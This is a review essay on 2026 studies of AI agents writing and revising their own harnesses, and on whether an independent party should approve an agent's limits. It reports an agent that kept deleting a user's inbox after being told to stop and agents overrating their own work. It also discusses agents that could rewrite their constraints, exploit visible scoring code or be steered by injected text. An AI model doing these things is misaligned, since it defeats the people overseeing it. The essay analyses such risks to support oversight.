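Xu's results give mixed support to the idea that each model needs its own harness. All four models added shorter outputs, time limits and some way of trimming the conversation within two rounds. After that they diverged, and the final harnesses ranged from 221 to 1,086 lines. Only Sol made the agent review its work in a fresh conversation, explaining in its notes that a second check in the same conversation tends to repeat the reasoning of the first.

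Even where models need different fixes, another model may be able to write them. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models revise the harnesses of three agents on three benchmarks. On each benchmark, the average improvements from the best and worst revisers differed by at most 3.1 points. Qwen3.5-9B, by far the smallest model, produced the largest gains on one benchmark, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. On a data-processing task the researchers examined closely, these two models wrote instructions with the same steps in the same order.

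The choice of agent mattered more. On SWE-bench Verified, revisions raised scores by up to 19.3 points for the agent running on Qwen3-235B but by only 2.6 for the one running on Claude Opus 4.6, which had less room to improve. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, gained only 4.4 points. Weak models often failed to open the new instructions or stopped following them partway through a task.

Surprisingly, a model with nine billion parameters matched Claude Opus 4.6 at this work, while GPT-5.6 Luna wrecked its own harness. This is most likely because they had different amounts of freedom. Lin and colleagues allowed changes only to prompts, stored notes and how-to documents, whereas Luna could rewrite the code that managed its memory. If so, letting an agent write its own instructions is much less risky than letting it rewrite the underlying software. These studies suggest that the traces should come from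 the governed agent, but that someone else can write the fix.

### What the agent can see

The argument from local context starts from rules that name things without identifying them, such as "the full test suite". Zheng and colleagues surveyed instruction files from 64 projects and measured how common such rules are. They classed 1,127 of the files' rules as system-observable, meaning they concern something software can detect, such as a command or the contents of a file.

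Only 26.4% of those 1,127 rules were complete as written. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, and 9.4% depended on the current task. Rules about the order of events or the movement of data needed project or task context most often, in 95% of cases.

The sample is small and favours recent projects that build AI agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the main folder of 6,006 out of 22,854 popular repositories. The 64 projects in the sample amount to about 1% of those 6,006. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but most projects probably don't spell out every command and path.

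Agents can fill in the missing details cheaply. Zheng and colleagues gave Codex, running GPT-5.5, the 607 rules in the survey that their enforcement system could apply, along with the projects the rules came from. Codex took 34 minutes to translate them all into code that the system accepted, at a cost of about three cents a rule. They estimate that an engineer would cost about $11 a rule.

Code that runs can still express the wrong rule. Claude Code drafted the rules in the trial where the system detected 77% of violations. Some rules were too narrow and missed violations, and others were too broad and blocked permitted actions. After the agent was given the violations it had missed and revised its rules once, detection rose to 95%, though on the same violations it had just used for the revision.

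There is good evidence that a designer who has never seen a project could not have written most of these rules, and that an agent that reads the project can. The survey does not show that the governed agent has to draft them itself. Most of the missing context is in the repository, where a developer or a second agent can also read it. In the violation trial, the agent that drafted the rules was not the agent they limited.

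The survey also leaves open who should ratify the draft. One of the rules that depended on the task was "Do not update dependencies without approval." The agent may be the only party that knows whether the user approved an update earlier in the conversation. If it could also decide what counts as approval, the rule would achieve little. For safety, Zheng and colleagues rely only on rules that are in place before the agent starts. They regard the rules an agent adds for itself as it works as a help to an agent that means well but makes mistakes.

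Local context may also matter less for doing the work well than for writing the rules. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 17 real programming tasks, varying how the agents received project instructions. The instructions had no measurable effect on whether the code was correct, and the 288 runs were enough to rule out an effect larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. The agents failed because they designed features badly or connected parts wrongly, and more information about the project would not have helped.

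*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compares files written by a language model with files written by the projects' own developers. The model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on one benchmark and 2% on another, differences that could easily be chance. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%, which could also be chance, but they did significantly better than the model-written ones. This is some evidence against having agents write general project advice. It is weaker evidence about rules, because both studies measured whether agents completed their tasks. A rule against pushing changes straight to a project's main branch can be worth having even if it never helps an agent finish a task.

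### Keeping up with new models

Anthropic cites its co-founder Chris Olah's remark that models like Claude are grown more than they are built, and adds that their capabilities are not always predictable. If so, an engineer cannot know what a new model needs until it exists. For example, engineers ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the old harness and found that it did not need the context resets that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had needed. An agent could run the same test as soon as a new model arrived, without waiting for an engineer to have time.

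Xu's second experiment suggests how quickly this can work, though it used new tasks instead of a new model. After the first five rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash each had two more rounds on Claw-Eval, a benchmark that includes work with images and video. GLM-5.3-Flash had no image viewer, so it added one. Sol had one but used it so often that it missed deadlines, so it limited how many images it could open. On tasks with images or video, Sol's score rose by 10 points and GLM-5.3-Flash's by 17.

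Sol's limit on itself was sensible, but another rule from the same two rounds made one category of tasks in GAIA2, a benchmark from the first experiment, impossible to complete, and Sol's GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. Xu had included 20 old tasks in each round to prevent this kind of damage, but those in the last round happened to include none from that category.

*TTHE* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets a model revise its harness during testing, with no correct answers to learn from. The same model solves the tasks, drafts new versions of the harness and judges which version to use, based only on traces and indirect signals from the runs. The method improved on a simple fixed harness across six benchmarks, but Nie and colleagues name the reliability of those signals as a central challenge. Their concern is understandable, since the agents in Anthropic's long-running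 experiments readily praised their own mediocre work.

Self-written rules can go out of date too. MiniMax M2.5's interruption after 50 tool messages suits a model that gets stuck, but it could hinder a successor that is still making progress at that point. Self-Harness and Xu's experiments kept each model fixed, so they don't show how well a self-written harness survives a change of model. A new model could repeat the process, but someone would still have to supply tasks hard enough to expose its weaknesses and an evaluator that can reliably tell success from failure.

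## The case for an independent party

In most of the experiments with self-written harnesses, researchers kept the evaluator and the acceptance rule out of the model's reach. People who favour an independent party would make that arrangement permanent for any rule that limits an agent. Most of them don't mind if the agent drafts the rule, but they object to the agent approving it, loosening it or deciding when it applies.

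The argument for an independent party has two premises. A limit matters most where the party it constrains would otherwise act differently, and it does not bind a party that can rewrite it. If both are true, someone other than the agent has to approve any limit that must hold against the agent's own choices.

A ban on deleting emails matters only when the agent has a reason to delete them. Deletion may look like the quickest way to finish a task, or an attacker may have hidden an instruction to delete in a message the agent reads (prompt injection). Liu mentions an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, that kept deleting a security researcher's inbox after being explicitly told to stop. The premise requires only that the rule gets in the way of something the agent is pursuing, not that the agent is malicious.

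Many other rules exist to help the agent, such as MiniMax M2.5's reminder to pick a smaller step after 50 tool messages. The argument gives no reason to take control of these rules away from the agent.

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign is not subject to the civil law because he can repeal it, and "he that can bind, can release". People seem to bind themselves when they give a friend their car keys before a party, but this works because the friend then holds the keys. An agent could likewise save a rule somewhere it cannot edit, but whoever controls that place then decides whether the rule stays. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) extends the worry about agents loosening their own constraints to legislation. An AI agent that helps make or enforce the law could write weaker cryptocurrency regulations, or enforce the existing ones less strictly, to remove obstacles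 to its own online transactions.

The conclusion is modest. It excludes the agent from ratifying its own limits, but it doesn't pick out anyone else as a good choice.

### Judges, clerks and access checks

In law, this argument is the rule that nobody may judge their own case. In Dr Bonham's Case (1610), London's College of Physicians had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence. The judge, Edward Coke, objected that the college was both judge and party because it would keep half of such fines. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) similarly argues that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies cannot audit their own financial statements and drug makers cannot approve their own drugs.

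The rule against judging one's own cause has always applied to foreseeable bias, even without proof that the judge was corrupt. An AI agent's stake in its own constraints is less obvious than that of a judge who collects the fines he imposes, but the agents in Anthropic's long-running experiments overrated their own work with no apparent gain.

In accounting, separation of duties means that the clerk who requests a payment may not approve it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, notes that the practice is centuries older than computers. Jing's design for AI agents is named after the Three Departments of imperial China, where one office drafted decisions, another reviewed them and a third carried them out. In a 1987 paper cited by Lee and Lee, David Clark and David Wilson brought the idea into computer security. Under their rules, whoever certifies a program that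 changes important data may not run it.

Another early source for this argument is Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems." Its principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object. The principle doesn't by itself settle who should write the policy, but checking every access achieves little if the agent can edit the list of permissions used in the check.

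Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted systems that reuse an old permission instead of checking again. When Lee and Lee's test system reused decisions for five seconds, it allowed 99 more requests after someone had revoked the agent's authority.

Some current harnesses implement these ideas. *L3M* (2026) describes one in which an agent can grant permissions to agents it starts but never to itself. In one example, the agent that builds a program cannot run it, and the agent that runs the program cannot change it.

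An agent may need to be kept from reading the code that scores its work, as well as from changing it. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) concerns systems in which models repeatedly revise programs to get a better score. Its design gives the model the objective, the constraints and a description of what the score measures, but hides the scoring code and returns only the result. A model that could read the code might write programs that exploit its gaps. None of the systems the paper compares with its own protects the scoring code's independence in this way.

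### Subject to policy, never its author

Lee and Lee, of Korea Trade Network, turn the general argument into the design principle that an agent is subject to the published policies and definitions that govern a system, but "never an author" of them. Their setting is a dataspace, a network in which companies share data under contracts that software can read. The software enforces a policy once someone publishes it, so Lee and Lee don't allow agents to publish policies.

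They state the result formally. Let `Σ_A` be the set of actions open to the agent, and `M` the stored policies and definitions. They make four assumptions:

- Publishing is not in `Σ_A`.
- The publishing software demands a certificate of approval.
- No sequence of actions in `Σ_A` can produce such a certificate.
- Every data-sharing agreement uses the policy that the data's owner has stored, whatever wording the other side sends.

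Then for every sequence `σ` of the agent's actions,

`M after σ = M before σ`

The last assumption is needed because agents also conduct the negotiations, and an agent that could slip new wording into an agreement would not need to publish anything. The proof is immediate, and Lee and Lee call the proposition "shallow by design". In 1976 Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can determine, for every access-control system, whether someone could eventually acquire a given right. Lee and Lee avoid this problem by removing the one operation that would let an agent change anyone's rights.

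The agent can still influence policy because it writes the drafts that people approve. Each certificate is valid for one exact draft and can be used only once, so the agent cannot swap the text after approval. However, the proposition does not rule out a tired reviewer approving a bad draft.

Lee and Lee also count definitions as part of the policy. Suppose a rule requires the software to mask all fields classed as identities, and an agent proposes to reclassify the consignee (the company receiving the goods) as a public trade fact. The change looks like a corrected label and doesn't alter the rule's text, but the rule would no longer protect the consignee's name. Someone other than the agent therefore has to approve changes to definitions too. The same reasoning applies to a coding agent that edits the tests it has to pass.

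### Why a second copy does not count

In Lee and Lee's example, one agent drafts a policy that a different agent has to obey. The drafting agent works inside the company that owns the data, and its only job is to examine an old database and propose terms for sharing it. Those terms limit a planning agent that works for the customer. The two agents could easily run on different models.

Lee and Lee treat them as one party anyway, because they assume that an attacker may control the reasoning of any agent. The drafter has to read column names and sample values from the database. A customer who got text into that database could hide an instruction in it, which might lead the drafter to propose loose terms for the customer's own agents. A company that both supplies and uses data may run everything on one agent platform, in which case the overlap is complete.

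So the conflict of interest applies to the whole class of agents, including a fresh copy of the same model. On this reasoning, it also applies to a rival company's model if an attacker can reach what that model reads. This standard is probably too strict as a protection against honest mistakes, since a different model may catch errors that the original would repeat. It makes more sense as a protection against attacks, since a different model doesn't help if the same planted text can mislead both.

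Several recent systems would fail the test. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes software that learns security policies from an agent's past runs. The software's internal judge and the agent it protects are separate calls to the same model, although an independent grader scores the results and the agent cannot rewrite its memory during a task. Lee and Lee point to another system, ActGov, in which a language model proposes policies based partly on records of attacks, which include text the attackers planted. An administrator is supposed to confirm each policy, but the fully automated version skips that step.

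Jing quotes an industry analysis on why separation of duties is harder to achieve with agents. Separation works for people because they cannot approve their own requests, but agents can do so "by routing through each other".

### Independence from the agent

The argument so far rules out only the agent approving its own limits, so a deployer's security team could approve them. If a hospital buys an agent from a software company, the hospital's security team is also independent of the designer, but not of the hospital's wish to get its work done.

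Many engineers want the owner of the platform an agent runs on to enforce the agent's limits as well as approve them. The software company Red Hat (2026) divides an agent system into a model, a harness that manages the loop, memory and tool calls, and a sandbox runtime that controls which files, programs and network addresses the agent may access. (In a wider sense, "harness" includes the sandbox.) Red Hat keeps the three separate because they have different security requirements and engineers update them at different times.

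Red Hat also argues that the operating system should impose limits that the model cannot change, because a model can reason its way around model-level safeguards. The kernel-level system of Zheng and colleagues is based on the same idea. Another argument is that the maker of a harness wants it to finish tasks with few interruptions, while the deployer owns the code, passwords and internal network that a reckless agent could damage.

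The deployer does not always have that much control. Anthropic lets customers run the code its hosted agents produce in the customers' own sandboxes, and Red Hat notes that customers are then responsible for isolation, policy enforcement and password protection inside those sandboxes. When the agent runs entirely in the vendor's cloud, the deployer may only be able to limit the agent's accounts and its access to outside systems.

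Red Hat sells a platform for running agents, so it has a commercial reason to want enforcement there. Its sandboxing feature was still a developer preview when it made the argument. The technical point holds whoever makes it, but it only concerns where rules are enforced, and a kernel will enforce a badly chosen rule as reliably as a good one.

### The United Nations University proposals

Liu's report for the United Nations University treats the harness as something institutions should document and approve in its own right. It makes thirteen recommendations, six technical and seven on policy. The views are Liu's and not necessarily the university's.

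Liu's central proposal is to separate three approvals that organisations often merge: those for the model, the configuration of the harness, and the application that people use. Most of the governance documents Liu reviewed do not mention the harness. An institution that approves a model may therefore unknowingly approve whatever tools, memory and powers someone later builds around it. Liu wants regulators and buyers to ask both which model it is and under what conditions it may act.

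To make a separate approval possible, the deployer would record the enabled tools, the permissions, the sandbox, the instruction files, how long the system keeps its records and how the harness shortens long conversations. If the deployer leaves out a recommended safeguard, it should document the omission as an accepted risk. Gertler and colleagues point out that a harness can change during a run, especially if the agent edits its own tools. A record made at approval may therefore not describe what later ran unless it also covers those changes.

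Liu also wants people to supervise what agents write for themselves. An attacker who influences one session could get an agent to save a malicious instruction in its notes, and in later sessions the agent might treat it as ordinary institutional knowledge. Liu suggests logging every change to the agent's memory and having the people responsible for a subject review changes to the related how-to files.

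The amount of scrutiny would depend on the risk. An agent that only reads internal documents needs less scrutiny than one that sends messages or changes databases. Liu imagines an agent that sorts case reports in several languages for a humanitarian agency. It can read approved sources and write to a structured case file, but it has no general internet access. Two people must approve anything that affects a beneficiary's status, and a person takes over if the agent runs out of steps before resolving a case.

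Most of these decisions would fall to the deployer, so the report mainly supports independence from the agent. Regulators would demand evidence and standards bodies could help define that evidence, but neither would write the rules for individual agents. Liu based the proposals on a review of existing research and software and did not test whether institutions that follow them have fewer incidents.

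### Independence from the designer

Independence from the designer matters most when a company deploys its own agent, or when an agent could harm people other than its designer and deployer. A security team inside the company cannot provide that independence, so some researchers want outside bodies to check AI systems.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how independent organisations might test whether a system meets requirements that others have set. These organisations would have no power to decide which risks deserve regulation. Separate institutions would set standards, license the evaluators and settle disputes. The paper also applies the rule against judging one's own cause to the evaluators, since an evaluator cannot credibly certify its own staff or methods.

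An outside body of this kind would examine the designer's constraints without drafting them. It would still have some influence over them, because a designer that fails the test has a reason to change its constraints.

### Context, speed and capture

An outsider may know too little about the project or the task to write a good rule or judge one. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* concedes a similar point about governments, which can require an evaluation but rarely have the expertise to design one. It proposes combining the judgement of independent professionals with automated systems that can apply that judgement widely.

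Lee and Lee argue that an outsider can set a useful outer limit without knowing how the agent will do its work. The owner of a trade document cannot predict how a customer's agent will divide a task among sub-agents, but can limit which fields a sub-agent may read, for what purpose, and how many times an agent may delegate. In their example, a sub-agent may read only public trade facts, and only for customs clearance. It may check product codes but may not look up the consignee's risk record, because the owner never agreed to let sub-agents see names.

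This is a good reply for rules about access to data, but it is less convincing for a rule such as "run the tests before committing", where most of the difficulty is in the local details. Lee and Lee have also not tested the ceiling, so nobody knows how often it would block work an expert would consider legitimate.

Outside approval can also be slow. In Lee and Lee's simulations, a central office needed one approver for every 20 to 138 member companies. They suggest that each company approve policies for its own data and send only changes to shared definitions to the central office. The agent still wouldn't make the decision, but whoever approved those policies would no longer be independent of the company. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal creates a different delay, because evaluators would have to review a system again whenever its underlying model changed. They would limit the burden by requiring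 outside checks only for risky uses. The same model might need no check for drafting emails but would need one for screening job applicants.

A rule written to cover everyone may not fit any particular setting well. Kalkar and colleagues worry about this themselves, since current plans for outside evaluation concentrate on the largest developers and on catastrophic risks. They fear that evaluators will become very good at answering developers' questions but have little to offer a school or an employer. They would therefore tie each finding to a particular version, purpose and group of users, and include people who know the setting in the evaluation team. This should produce better judgements, but it also requires more evaluations and more specialists, which worsens the problem of speed.

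The most serious objection to an independent party is that the companies it regulates may capture it. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could try another agency if one refused a top rating. As a result, agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

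Under the proposal, AI companies would pay for evaluations without choosing their evaluators. The law would require the companies to pay into a common fund, and an administrator independent of both the companies and the evaluators would assign evaluators to companies. The United States already funds its oversight of company auditors through compulsory fees. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta, for example, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta for further money. The proposal would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. The four people who wrote it are all affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they also have a stake in its adoption.

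Pooled funding would not remove every source of bias. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that qualified evaluators are few and that many share professional circles and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which considers authority over groups of AI agents, recommends published reasons for decisions and independent appeals, but warns that the appeals can reproduce the same biases. A deployer's security team has a simpler version of the problem because it usually answers to the managers who want the agent to finish quickly.

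## Whether agents write harnesses as well as people do

When an agent improves its own harness, researchers usually compare the result with a deliberately bare starting point, as Zhang and colleagues did in the Self-Harness experiments. Beating a bare harness doesn't show that agents write harnesses as well as engineers do. Testing that requires running a model-written harness and a human-written one on the same tasks, ideally with the same model in both. Xu did this, and three of his four models wrote harnesses that scored about as well as Codex or Claude Code. Other comparisons from 2026 are less favourable to agents, and the results depend heavily on the kind of work.

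### Building a harness from almost nothing

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessDev*, asked six models to build complete harnesses for code, writing, machine-learning experiments and search, and then to improve them. The researchers judged the harnesses on five existing benchmarks, with 2,207 tasks in all, and hid the evaluation tasks from the models during development.

In the creation stage, each model received a few example cases and a seed, a minimal harness that ran but scored zero on every benchmark. According to Daniel Vaughan's summary of *HarnessDev* (2026), the seed could parse text, list the available tools and keep a log. It had no main loop, no policy for using tools, no way to track its state and no checks on its output. The models drafted their harnesses inside human-written ones, Codex for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code for the rest.

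Each model then ran the tasks under the harness it had written. The last row gives the score of established human-written harnesses.

| Author of the harness | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 44.0 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 22.8 |
| Human engineers | 86.2 |

The human figure equals the average of the human-written references' scores on four of the five benchmarks. It apparently leaves out MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning experiments and on which the human-written reference did poorly. The gap varies from benchmark to benchmark, as the scores for Opus 4.8 show.

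| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 with its own harness | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Pro (repairing software) | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 52.4 | 92.2 |
| EQ-Bench3 (writing) | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| MLE-bench (share of medals won) | 32.9 | 24.0 |

The result on writing is practically a tie. On machine-learning experiments, Opus's harness clearly beat the reference harness the researchers selected, though it might not beat the best one an engineer could build. Companies compete hard on coding and search agents, so the reference harnesses for those tasks may be stronger.

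The models added a median of about 17,000 lines to the seed across their 18 coding harnesses, but only one harness saved its progress at regular intervals. An engineer who had lost a long run to a crash would probably have thought to include this.

Wu and colleagues also ran the harnesses with a single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The SWE-Pro score of Opus's harness fell from 69.3 to 33.0. Vaughan takes this as a sign that Opus had tailored the harness to itself, but Gemini may be worse at repairing software. On BrowseComp, the harness that Qwen 3.7 Max wrote scored 32.3 with Qwen and 49.9 with Gemini. Changing the model inside a harness changes both the model's skill and its fit with the harness, and these scores cannot separate the two effects.

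### Revising a harness

The evolution stage of the study provides better evidence about fit. The models revised their own harnesses over ten rounds, using feedback from a visible set of tasks. The researchers then measured the change on held-out tasks, once with the model that wrote the harness and once with Gemini. The table gives the changes in points for four of the models.

| Author | Visible tasks | Held-out, own model | Held-out, Gemini |
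|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +5.9 | +3.8 | −10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +13.4 | +3.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +13.9 | +1.4 | −1.1 |

Here the same model runs the harness before and after the revisions, so the last column does not depend on how good Gemini is at the tasks. GPT-5.5's changes helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Gemini, which supports the argument that different models need different harnesses. A company that switches models may therefore have to discard some of the changes the old model wrote for itself.

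The two models with the largest gains on visible tasks kept only a small part of those gains on held-out tasks. The models were also poor at deciding when to stop. Only two of the nine versions they declared final did as well on held-out tasks as the best version the same model had produced earlier. Choosing which version to keep is more like approving a harness than writing one, and a person with a set of held-out tasks could have chosen better.

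*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the harness by having one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, do all the tasks. Its harness began as a simple loop with a command line and a way to submit an answer. Nine other models each had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to revise it to improve the score on 160 visible tasks. The final test used 448 hidden tasks. The researchers scored the results with the graders from five existing benchmarks, using another model, Qwen3.7-Plus, where the grading needed a judge. For the human baseline, they combined three harnesses that engineers had built, one for each kind of task.

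| Author of the harness | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 |
| Human engineers | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The best model-written harnesses came within two points of the human-written ones overall. Most of the improvement was in search. The starting harness had no search tool, and Sol wrote one, along with a program that strips clutter from web pages. None of the nine models matched the human-written harness on office work, which Huang and colleagues say is because specialised workflows are hard to discover.

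The models' lead on general tasks is too small to count as a win, though Huang and colleagues describe it as one. The agent got credit for a task only if it succeeded in all three attempts. Sol and Qwen led the engineers by 38 tasks to 36, out of 64, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

The choice of tasks probably enlarged the gains over the starting harness. Huang and colleagues tried 2,329 tasks under 12 harnesses that models had written earlier. They dropped 397 tasks on which the better harnesses did not improve results, then favoured those where the improvement was largest. But each model had to write one harness for all three kinds of work, while the human baseline used a specialised harness for each.

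Cost is a strong argument for having models write harnesses. A run with Sol cost over $500, but GLM-5.2 reached an overall score of 43.5 for less than $40, and DeepSeek V4 Pro added 9.4 points to the starting score for under a dollar.

The study also contains a small test of whether a model writes better harnesses for itself than for other models. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each revised harnesses for three models. GLM-5.2's revisions beat Qwen3.7-Max's by 1.3 points on harnesses for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 2.0 on those for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 5.7 on those for GLM-5.2 itself. The 5.7-point lead comes from general tasks, where Qwen3.7-Max's revisions cut GLM-5.2's score from 73.4 to 46.9. The two models' revisions were nearly level on office work, and Qwen3.7-Max's were ahead on search. A single bad edit could account for the whole lead, so it is weak evidence that models write better harnesses for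 themselves.

### Better harnesses or more attempts

Revising a harness involves attempting many tasks repeatedly, and more attempts raise scores even if the harness stays the same. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the reported improvement comes from these extra attempts. They compared four ways to use a budget of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the command-line benchmark used in Self-Harness. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini each did the tasks and made their own revisions to a starting harness that had a single command-line tool.

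The table gives average results for the three models. In the first column, the agent had no tests to check whether an attempt had worked. In the second, it had tests, and a task counts as solved if at least one of the five attempts passed.

| Use of the budget | No tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Retrying with notes on the last attempt | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Revising one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
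| Revising a separate harness for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

A single attempt with the starting harness succeeded 68.2% of the time. Without tests, revising a shared harness did slightly worse than leaving it unchanged. GPT-5.4's success rate fell the most, from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, trying the task again was a better use of effort than revising the harness.

A good harness remains useful after the budget is spent, whereas a successful retry solves only one task, so it is fairer to test a harness on new tasks. Wang and colleagues also ran this test. They let the models revise the harness on 45 tasks, used another 10 to pick the best version and tried it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

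With so few tasks, the test could have missed a real gain of a few points, but the result still contrasts sharply with the held-out gains in Self-Harness. The models in Self-Harness started with much lower success rates, which left more failures to fix. Self-Harness also used held-out scores to help choose the edits, whereas Wang and colleagues did not use their final 34 tasks this way.

The result was the opposite for games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar visual games whose rules the player must discover, and scores depend on how efficiently the agent plays compared with people. Wang and colleagues began with VISTA, a harness other researchers had designed for these games, and turned off the part that updates its memory. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it kept retrying under this fixed harness and 77.5 when it could also rewrite the harness as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from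 21.1 to 38.2.

The agents also beat VISTA with its memory turned back on, which scored 59.3 with Opus and 25.9 with Terra. The extra gain came from tools and instructions that the agents wrote during play, such as a program that compares successive frames. On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the agents started from Claude Code and Codex. Rewriting the harness raised their average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

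The useful knowledge in these games comes only from playing them, so an engineer could not have put it into the harness beforehand. The agent also gets continual feedback on how well it is doing, and each harness has to work for only one game. Even here, the advantage may be temporary, because VISTA's designers report perfect scores on the same 25 ARC-AGI-3 games with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.0.

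### What the drafter gets to see

In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, wrote harnesses for other models and could read the code, scores and traces of every earlier draft. In one experiment, the harness chose which labelled examples to show GPT-OSS-120B, which had to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of chemical reactions. These predictions were scored against the datasets' correct answers.

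The best draft of the harness reached 48.6% on hidden test data. ACE, the strongest of the human-designed methods compared, reached 40.9% and used more than four times as much additional text. Most of the gain came from the legal cases, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%, while ACE stayed slightly ahead on chemistry. The same harness also beat ACE on nine datasets not used in the search, 73.1% to 70.2%.

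Lee and colleagues then limited what the drafter could see. The table gives the drafts' accuracy on the tasks used for the search.

| Information about earlier drafts | Median draft | Best draft |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and raw traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

The summaries, which a language model wrote, were almost useless. An ordinary draft by an author with the traces was better than the best draft by an author without them. A small decision can cause a failure many steps later, and a summary can easily leave it out. An independent party drafting harnesses would therefore need the agent's full records, which in a hospital or a bank would contain confidential data.

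The drafter also improved on Terminus-KIRA, a harness written by human engineers, on Terminal-Bench 2. With Opus 4.6 doing the tasks, the pass rate was 76.4% with the drafter's harness and 74.7% with Terminus-KIRA, a difference of one or two tasks out of 89. The best human-written harness on the public leaderboard scored 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its published code. Their own result is also hard to interpret, because they searched for harnesses and tested them on the same 89 tasks, a practice Wang and colleagues object to.

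The classification work may not need a strong outside author. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model that edited its own harness and reached comparable accuracy. But the researchers had trained the model to make these edits, so the gain did not come from the harness alone.

Agents do worst when they write before they have seen any failures. A skill is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 87 tasks with skills that experienced contributors supplied, and used fixed tests to decide whether an agent succeeded. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

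For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills and then solve the task using only those. The changes are in percentage points.

| Agent | Pass rate without skills | With its own skills | With curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | −8.1 | +18.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | −11.3 | +19.7 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | −11.5 | +24.8 |

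The traces suggest three causes: the agent sometimes never found the skills it had written, writing them sometimes took effort away from the task, and the skills sometimes contained mistakes stated with confidence. The size of the loss is uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports results from an earlier version of the benchmark in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average. The reported gain from curated skills is probably too high as well, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

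On another version of the same benchmark, Lin and colleagues had models write skills after reading records of the agent's earlier attempts. These skills raised scores by up to 5.8 points for Opus 4.6 and up to 15.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The studies used different models and procedures, but together with the experiment on traces, they suggest that models write poor instructions mainly when they have to guess what will go wrong.

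Developers write better general project files, such as AGENTS.md, than models do, and a similar explanation may apply. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* puts the developers' average lead at 7% and advises projects to leave out model-written files for now. A model that drafts such a file from the code mostly repeats what the agent could read for itself. The study therefore recommends that people include only what the README lacks, such as unusual conventions.

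Such files may mainly make agents faster. Khatri cites an earlier study in which the files reduced running time and the amount of text the agent produced. In Khatri's own tests, a project's real AGENTS.md did not help the agents pass any task they had narrowly failed.

### Writing a revision and profiting from it

A good revision helps only if the agent uses it. Lin and colleagues therefore measured the two abilities separately. Let `Δ(f, e)` be the change in agent `f`'s pass rate after model `e` has revised its harness, compared with the unrevised one. Then

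`Δ_update(e) = the average of Δ(f, e) over three agents f`

`Δ_benefit(f) = the largest Δ(f, e) over three revisers e`

The first number, which measures how well a model revises harnesses, differed little between models, and no model was consistently the best. Qwen3-235B came first on SWE-bench Verified, with an average gain of 8.2 points, and last on a tool-use benchmark, with 0.6. There was no human-written harness for comparison, so the models could all be poor at revising.

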